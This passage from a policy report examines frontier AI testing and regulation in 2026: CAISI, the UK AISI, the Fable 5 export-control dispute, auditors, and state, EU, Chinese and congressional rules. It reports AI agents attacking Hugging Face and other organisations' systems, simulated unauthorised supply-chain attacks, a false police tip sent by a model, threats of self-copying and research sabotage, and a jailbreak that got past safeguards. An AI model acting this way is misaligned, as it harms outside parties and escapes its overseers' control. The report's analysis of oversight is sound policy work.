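CAISI's agreements with developers cover more than the order does. CAISI made the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May 2026, also allow tests in classified facilities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some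 of unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

| | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI agreements | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the testing? | NSA, with other agencies | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | AISI |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | No |
| What do they test for? | Cyber capabilities | National security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical weapons | Cyber, chemical and biological abilities, influence on people, and unsafe behaviour |
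| Do they test after release? | The order has no provision for it | Yes | Yes |
| What can the public see? | The order, but not the benchmarks | Little since CAISI stopped publishing | Many results and methods |

CAISI describes itself as industry's main point of contact for testing, yet the order gives the decision about covered models to the NSA and only a consulting role to CAISI's parent, NIST, so Halden might have to deal with both CAISI and the NSA. Control over CAISI has also been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there, to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), some critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings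 to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and money. Both could be right. Publishing results regularly would be the easiest protection against interference, because outsiders could at least see when the results stopped or changed in tone.

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that month that it had shared its results mostly with the British government and developers. It now publishes much more. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, and that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The second finding is about what a model tends to do, which a benchmark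 of cyber skill would not show.

AISI can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In summer 2026 it estimated that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as capable at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A 30-day review therefore takes up roughly a seventh to a quarter of the time before attackers can download a similar model. That delay is acceptable if defenders have access to the model during the review, but wasteful if the model is only waiting in a queue.

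For access to closed models, AISI depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the developers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, and that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. An American official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take early access for granted. A country that relies on another country's companies for early warning can lose that warning at short notice, even when the companies are willing to provide it.

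### Can a review before release come too late?

Halden's engineers began using Heron on 1 October, so by 30 January, when the government could first get its 30 days of access, Heron would have been in use inside the company for four months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains that this matters because a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars, by contrast, because the main danger begins when customers drive them.

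METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Thieves could steal the weights. An employee could misuse the model, perhaps with far fewer safeguards than customers would face. Or the model could pursue a goal that nobody intended, even during training, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Delaying a release is an especially weak protection against theft. A company can end the danger from internal use by switching the model off, but a thief can still take the weights.

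In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered other organisations' systems during testing and research, which supports METR's argument. METR considered tests before release probably necessary but insufficient. It wanted developers to forecast their next models' abilities and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before many employees used a model. It also asked for better security and internal monitoring, public policies on when to continue scaling up, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The order lets a developer ask about a model still in development, but it ties the 30 days to the date on which partners receive the model, which might never come for a model that Halden kept for its own use.

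A review during development would take place in September, before Heron got access to Halden's code and servers. The reviewers would spend less time on what customers might do and more on Halden itself. They would check which employees can copy the weights, whether test agents can reach the internet, who reads the alerts at night, and whether anyone has tried the shutdown procedure. If they found problems, Halden could fix its network before doing the riskiest tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill, so a rule that only required earlier tests could have made the attack happen sooner.

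There are practical objections to testing models during development. A model in training changes every day, so test results go out of date quickly. A large developer may have dozens of experimental runs at once, and examining them all would occupy every competent tester in the country. Giving more outsiders access also increases the number of people who could leak or steal something. It seems best to review the company's containment and security once or twice a year, and to test individual models only at a few fixed points, such as before the largest training runs and before wide internal use. OpenAI's own rules now include a review before a model moves from research to staff use, so the idea is workable, though OpenAI runs that review itself.

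### Who should check the developer?

A review of security, staff and procedures is close to an external audit, and governments may not have enough people to do many of these reviews. One proposal is to license independent verification organisations, which several American laws and bills already provide for. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes such an organisation as a licensed, expert-led body that checks whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. Lawmakers would decide which risks the verifiers should check.

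A verifier can find only what the developer lets it see. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and given them very short deadlines. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, so that readers can tell a light audit from a thorough one. Level 1 matches current best practice. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company more broadly. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither level 3 nor level 4 is technically feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The companies that signed the White House accord have voluntarily agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and it would be useful to know which level those auditors will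 work at.

Money is the more awkward problem. Suppose a verification firm earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from Halden. If a harsh report on Heron led Halden to hire another firm, the verifier would lose 40% of its income. Even honest staff may therefore find reasons to describe a serious fault as moderate.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want alternatives to letting the audited company pay. Kalkar and colleagues discuss a fund that would separate the companies that pay from the organisations that evaluate them. If every developer paid into it and somebody else assigned the work, a verifier would no longer lose a client over a harsh report. But whoever ran the fund could favour verifiers with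 convenient opinions, so the fund would need protection from politicians as well as from developers.

The verifiers need checking too. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for critical uses and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them.

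In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" access. This could solve the access problem and allow checks during development, as METR wanted. But it makes independence harder, because evaluators who work alongside the staff they assess may come to see problems the way those staff do. Kalkar and colleagues point to early tensions over what the evaluators may publish. A contract that lets evaluators publish their conclusions, and lets the company remove only specified kinds of secret information, would help more than a promise of cooperation.

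The two papers differ on what a verifier should examine. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a particular version of a system in a particular use, rather than to a developer or a family of models. In their example, a model both drafts emails and screens job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, since testing one part in isolation can give a false picture of the total risk. Each approach is right for some questions. A verifier would need to examine how an employer uses Heron to judge whether it treats job applicants fairly, and to examine Halden itself to find out whether 400 people can copy the model's weights.

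The company-wide audit matters more for decisions about frontier releases, because the worst dangers don't depend on how one customer uses the model. But the rule about versions should still apply to tests of the model. If Halden releases a stronger Heron in June, February's finding about what Heron could do to a hospital network is no longer valid, though the audit of Halden's locks and staff procedures may still be valid.

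## What happens when a government intervenes without a settled process?

Executive Order 14409 leaves the final decision about a release to the developer. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two Anthropic models that were already in use, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. The government had no published procedure for imposing such restrictions.

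### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

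Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then got past some of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

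Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by a Reuters reporter who saw the letter. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details and that officials offered only spoken evidence of a jailbreak.

On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also more often blocks harmless coding requests, which then go to a weaker model. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". It was not clear which changes had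 persuaded the officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### Where the accounts conflict

Much of what is known about the day before the letter comes from unnamed sources. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a White House call about something else. Officials suggested that he tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did, and added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

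The table compares the two sides' accounts. It draws on those reports, Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026), and public posts by Anthropic and the White House adviser David Sacks.

| Disputed point | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Was the launch approved? | Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order | The government knew of the launch and approved it |
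| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours asking it to withdraw the model | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes and no details |
| Did it refuse to act? | Amodei refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It made a cyber weapon usable | Weaker public models could find the same faults |

Even the accounts from Anthropic's side vary. One source told Axios that the government "did not object" to the launch, while the company claims the government explicitly approved it. Since the government had no formal approval to give, both accounts could describe the same conversations.

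The evidence on how serious the jailbreak was favours Anthropic. The company tried the exploit task on at least eight other models, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. Amazon also had little reason to exaggerate the problem, since it had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic.

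The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic promptly removed a global telecommunications company when asked. The National Security Agency had reportedly pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never meant to have all of Fable 5's safeguards.

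### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get it. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

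The weak point is the claim that someone who sends a model a question and gets an answer has received controlled technology. The weights stay on the developer's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

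The government could argue in two ways that access to Fable 5 transfers controlled technology. A foreign company could train its own model on a huge number of Fable 5's answers, so access might transfer the technology gradually. Alternatively, an answer that helps someone build attack software might itself be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026) considers this second theory arguable in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises doubts about both arguments, because export rules don't treat theoretical access as a release of technology and Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order.

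Export control was also poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, whom the order did not cover. Yet it applied to foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem, and to allied governments that wanted the model for defence. The policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited to what they are trying to do", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

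### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

Before the Fable 5 dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model to partners the government had approved. The reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It released the model to a small group, told the government who was in the group, and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It made the model generally available on 9 July.

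The day before, a White House official denied having cleared the model, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted." Eight days earlier, Lutnick had used the word "approve" for Fable 5.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and no one has reported that officials threatened it. It had been discussing the release with them since before the Fable 5 order. But it received the request while Anthropic's models were under export controls, and after an official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. The executive order was voluntary in June 2026, but that word poorly described the choice facing developers of the most capable models.

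### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an official said the government had finished the order's voluntary testing framework on time, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went through it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

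Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. As a result, outsiders could not see the procedure or its results.

The problem with intervening without a settled process became clearer in September, when the White House asked for American agencies to test new models before Britain's AISI did. The request may have followed the executive order, which puts the US government ahead of other trusted partners. But the public could not tell whether the White House was applying a rule or making an exception. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the order's classified threshold with EU law, which publicly sets out when the AI Office may demand information or evaluate a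 model.

### The case for secrecy and speed

The government has good reasons to act quickly and to keep some things secret. If a jailbreak gives strangers a skilled hacker's abilities, they can use it the same afternoon, and a public consultation would alert them to it. A developer that knew the classified threshold could train a model to score just below it. Explaining how officials knew about a suspicious user might expose an intelligence source. Officials also say they tried persuasion first, and one told Axios, "Our hands were tied."

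These reasons justify a fast temporary order and some secret evidence, but not withholding that evidence from Anthropic, which needed it to repair the fault, or hiding the procedure. Police can keep a search warrant secret until they use it, but the rules for getting one are public.

### Two readings of the same events

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) treats the Fable 5 order as an example of decisions that depend on a company's relationship with the White House. Sexton wants predictable rules, and decisions that are time-limited and reversible where possible. The memo concludes that review before release should be mandatory and that models that fail should stay off the market. CAISI or licensed private verifiers could run the reviews, and Sexton wants CAISI to receive at least $100 million a year.

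In an August commentary, the libertarian Cato Institute blames the same events on a "licensing system in disguise". Cato argues that such a system may be worse than a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, because a drug regulator must decide on technical grounds, within limits set by Congress, and companies can challenge its reasons. Cato also opposes drug-style approval for AI, because it expects such a regulator to favour some companies and punish others for political reasons.

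Mandatory review would not have prevented the Fable 5 dispute, because the government had already helped test the model and Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak only after its release. Sexton does ask for oversight to continue after release, and a procedure for recalling a model would have mattered more here than a mandatory test. The memo's claim that GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities is weakly supported, because the source it cites compares the two models as coding tools.

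Cato claims companies that skip the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part in testing and still faced an order, which supports a different worry, that cooperation offers a company little protection.

Cato and Sexton both want Congress to replace improvised decisions with predictable ones. They disagree about whether developers should have to wait for approval, and therefore about how much harm a biased official could do. Sexton concedes that giving CAISI this authority would leave room for White House interference. Clear rules make favouritism easier to detect, but the power to withhold approval makes it more damaging because an official can hurt a company just by not responding.

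### What a defined process would have changed

An official with the power to stop a model may stop a harmless one, leave a dangerous one in use, or use the power to punish a company. A defined process makes all three easier to notice and correct. Such a process needs at least seven things.

| Requirement | What happened with Fable 5 | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Published scope | The department had never applied export controls to the use of an AI model | Anthropic could have prepared, for instance by verifying some users' nationality |
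| Criteria | There was no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity | Officials would have had to compare Fable 5 with models already on sale |
| A deadline | Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to act, and the order is not known to have had an end date | The order would have lapsed unless officials renewed it with evidence |
| Written reasons | Lutnick named a risk but gave no details of the jailbreak | Anthropic could have started on the right repair that evening |
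| A route of appeal | Anthropic negotiated privately, and a customer sued | Someone independent could have examined the evidence within days |
| Equal treatment | Other models could do what Amazon reported, but faced no order | Officials would have had to restrict those models too or explain the difference |
| Protection for secrets | Anthropic heard only a spoken account | Approved staff could have seen the evidence without making it public |

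Anthropic has proposed judging a jailbreak by four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique mostly amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults. It might score 1 out of 10 on each of the first two criteria and 9 on each of the others. Adding the scores gives 20 out of 40, which looks moderately serious. But a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is harmless however easy it is, so a sensible rule would require a minimum score on the first criterion before counting the rest. The government should not leave the choice of rule to Anthropic, which would be subject to it.

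A deadline matters because evidence that justifies a short stop may not justify a long one. Suppose officials see a 5% chance that a jailbreak is as bad as they fear, and that if it is, each day of access would cause $2 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a day. If withdrawing the model costs its users $50 million a day, officials should withdraw it. After two days of tests, they find that older models can do the same thing and lower their estimate to 1%. The expected harm is now $20 million a day, so they should restore access. These figures are invented, but comparing Fable 5 with older models could have changed the real estimate just as quickly. If emergency orders lapsed after a week, officials would have needed to justify this one by 19 June, but the controls lasted until 30 June.

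An appeal would have to move just as fast. CAISI could check the technical facts, and a judge could decide whether they met the legal test. The judge could read any classified evidence in private, as American judges already do in some cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers eventually tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If officials had asked for that opinion on 12 June, they might have left the model in use or ended the restrictions much sooner.

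Equal treatment is harder to judge. The government also limited GPT-5.6 because of the model's hacking ability, so Anthropic was not the only company affected. But OpenAI received a request before it launched its model, while Anthropic received an order after launch. That difference could reflect timing, Anthropic's conduct or hostility towards the company. Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Written reasons in both cases would have helped a court tell these explanations apart.

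The government could keep its cyber benchmarks secret and still publish who may issue an order, what they must show, how long the order lasts and how a company can challenge it. The August framework may already answer some of these questions, but customers and allied governments haven't seen the answers and so can't rely on them.

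## What do laws and bills now require?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but California, New York, Illinois, the European Union, South Korea and China all have laws that apply to them. Customers and allied governments can already rely on these published rules. The least strict laws require developers to disclose how they handle risks, and others also require outside audits. The EU can order a model off its market, and China tests public AI services before they launch.

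Suppose Halden, the invented developer of the hacking-capable model Heron, used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model and took in $600 million last year.

### Disclosure in California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Halden's revenue is above that, so it has to meet them. If its revenue were $400 million, it would only have to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about certain incidents.

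A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. This last duty is unusual because most rules begin to apply only when a model is released.

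SB 53 doesn't set a capability threshold or require any particular safeguard, so Halden could write a framework that lets its models give a lot of help with a toxic agent. But once Halden has published the framework, breaking it violates state law, and so does making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Halden can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These rules partly address the problem of companies quietly dropping their safety promises, but they also give legally cautious companies a reason to promise less.

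The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. In the earlier hypothetical, three more months of testing cost a company $200 million in lost sales. A $1 million fine would not change that company's decision, although the publicity of a lawsuit might.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Those recipients don't include private evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law might give little help to a researcher in the position Tomek Korbak describes, dismissed over how he had communicated with METR.

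New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much stricter. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended act closely follows California's law and drops the ban. It applies from 1 January 2027 to developers above the same $500 million threshold, and the maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million.

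New York still goes further than California in two respects. It requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It is also setting up an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The state's attorney general brings any lawsuit.

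South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers all kinds of AI. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines. The maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the act depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

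### Audits that a developer cannot skip

Legislators have repeatedly proposed outside checks and then removed them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to SB 53 that developers hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. A similar requirement in RAISE met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed text. A pending Massachusetts bill follows the same compromise, requiring developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

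Unlike earlier laws, Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, requires outside audits of frontier developers. A pending Michigan bill would do the same. One state's rule could have wide effects, because auditors examine how a company secures its model weights, and the company uses those same weights to serve customers everywhere. How much other states learn will depend on how much of the audit becomes public.

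California added two AI audit laws in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. As introduced, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. SB 813, as introduced, had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and gave developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries.

That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification without forcing them to. But it would also make lenient certifiers more valuable to them, and someone injured by a wrongly certified model might get no compensation. Enrolment and conduct rules are a more modest but useful step, because a compulsory audit does little good if anyone can call themselves an auditor.

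### The EU's power to order a model off the market

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models pose systemic risk. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. Following the EU's Code of Practice is one way to show compliance.

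These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, who may ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require safeguards. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

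The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million. Unlike California's $1 million maximum, this is more than the $200 million the hypothetical company lost by waiting.

However, a company does not need the Commission's approval to sell a model. Halden must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Heron has passed, or will pass, the EU's computation threshold. It may then start selling Heron before any official has tested it, at the risk that the Commission will later object.

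The escapes of 2026 will probably be the first serious test of these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the act therefore does not cover the incidents.

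The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. That probably does not cover the agents' attack on Hugging Face's servers, because nobody planned it. The Commission has a better argument about models that were already on sale, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been on the market for months when it sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the Commission loses on the other models, the EU's rules will have a large gap, because much of the danger in 2026 came from those models.

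### Tests before launch in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial and national officials examine a public chatbot before it launches, so in practice the filing works much like a licence.

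The tests are more specific than anything in the American laws. A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, requires providers to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Providers test the model on at least 1,000 of these, drawn at random, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a third set that it ought to answer.

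The limit on needless refusals is a good idea that few Western proposals include. Without it, a developer could pass a safety test by making its model refuse almost anything that sounds risky, which hurts legitimate users. The 90% requirement is less impressive, because a service could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass.

The bigger limitation is that most of the 31 risks covered by the questions concern the content of answers, including subversion, discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy. A model could pass while being able to break into a hospital's network. China's process is the strictest on this list, but it mostly regulates content rather than dangerous capabilities. The rules also apply to public services in mainland China, so they don't directly govern a Chinese company that publishes open weights for developers abroad. A provider that breaks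 the rules may have to suspend its service and may face penalties under China's data and cybersecurity laws.

The table compares the five laws for which a developer would most need a calendar.

| Law | Who is covered? | Main duty | Enforcer and maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
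| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue line | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, for the risk duties | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the ministry | Science ministry; 30 million won | 22 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; the strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks and report incidents | Commission; 3% of turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal | Duties 2 August 2025, powers 2 August 2026 |
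| China's Interim Measures | Public AI services in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and file | Internet regulator; suspension and penalties under other laws | 15 August 2023 |

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. The oldest began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

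The July bill built on the state laws and had government-licensed verifiers audit the largest developers. It defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its penalty was much tougher than California's. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, puts it at up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that left one violation uncorrected for 90 days could owe $90 million.

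Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The other two proposals are newer. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and each would let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who does the testing, whether the government sets the standard, and what happens if an official doesn't act.

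Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a private verification organisation would check Halden, but Heron would not have to meet a binding federal safety standard. Halden could release the model unless the government blocked the release.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside Halden. They would test Heron before Halden's engineers began using it widely, and again before customers did. Heron would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block its release if the danger seemed unacceptable. CAISI could also limit the growth of capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

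The MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, but it is a licensing law, so officials could stop Heron's release simply by not responding. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. That description fits the administration's treatment of Fable 5 better than it fits the executive order, which rules out a licensing requirement for its own reviews.

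SAFE seems the best match for the incidents of 2026 because it most clearly requires testing models before internal use. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. That rule would clearly help Hugging Face, since OpenAI never told its agents to attack the company. It would do less for the victims of a criminal who deliberately used Heron to break into a hospital, because the model would be doing what its user intended. In October a House Democrat had proposed a separate draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

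The choice between government and private testers depends on whether people worry more that a private verifier may fear losing a client or that a government tester may fear the White House. CAISI's staff have already been reporting informally to the White House. SAFE would give CAISI a larger role despite doubts about its independence, though CAISI can also use intelligence about weapons that no private firm would see.

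SAFE would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, its main requirements would apply from September 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt a model before the government had finished the standards for judging models. Howard Lutnick restricted Fable 5 in a similar situation. The sponsors promise due process, and Jacobs says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those protections would need to take effect on the same day as the emergency power.

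None of the three bills is close to becoming law. When the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, any bills that have not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress. Democrats will control it, but President Trump could veto what they pass. Only SAFE has sponsors from both parties, and only one of them is a Republican. In September, opponents blocked even a narrower bill, which would have given the government 45 days of access to new models, compared with a maximum of 30 in the executive order.

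### Should federal law displace state law?

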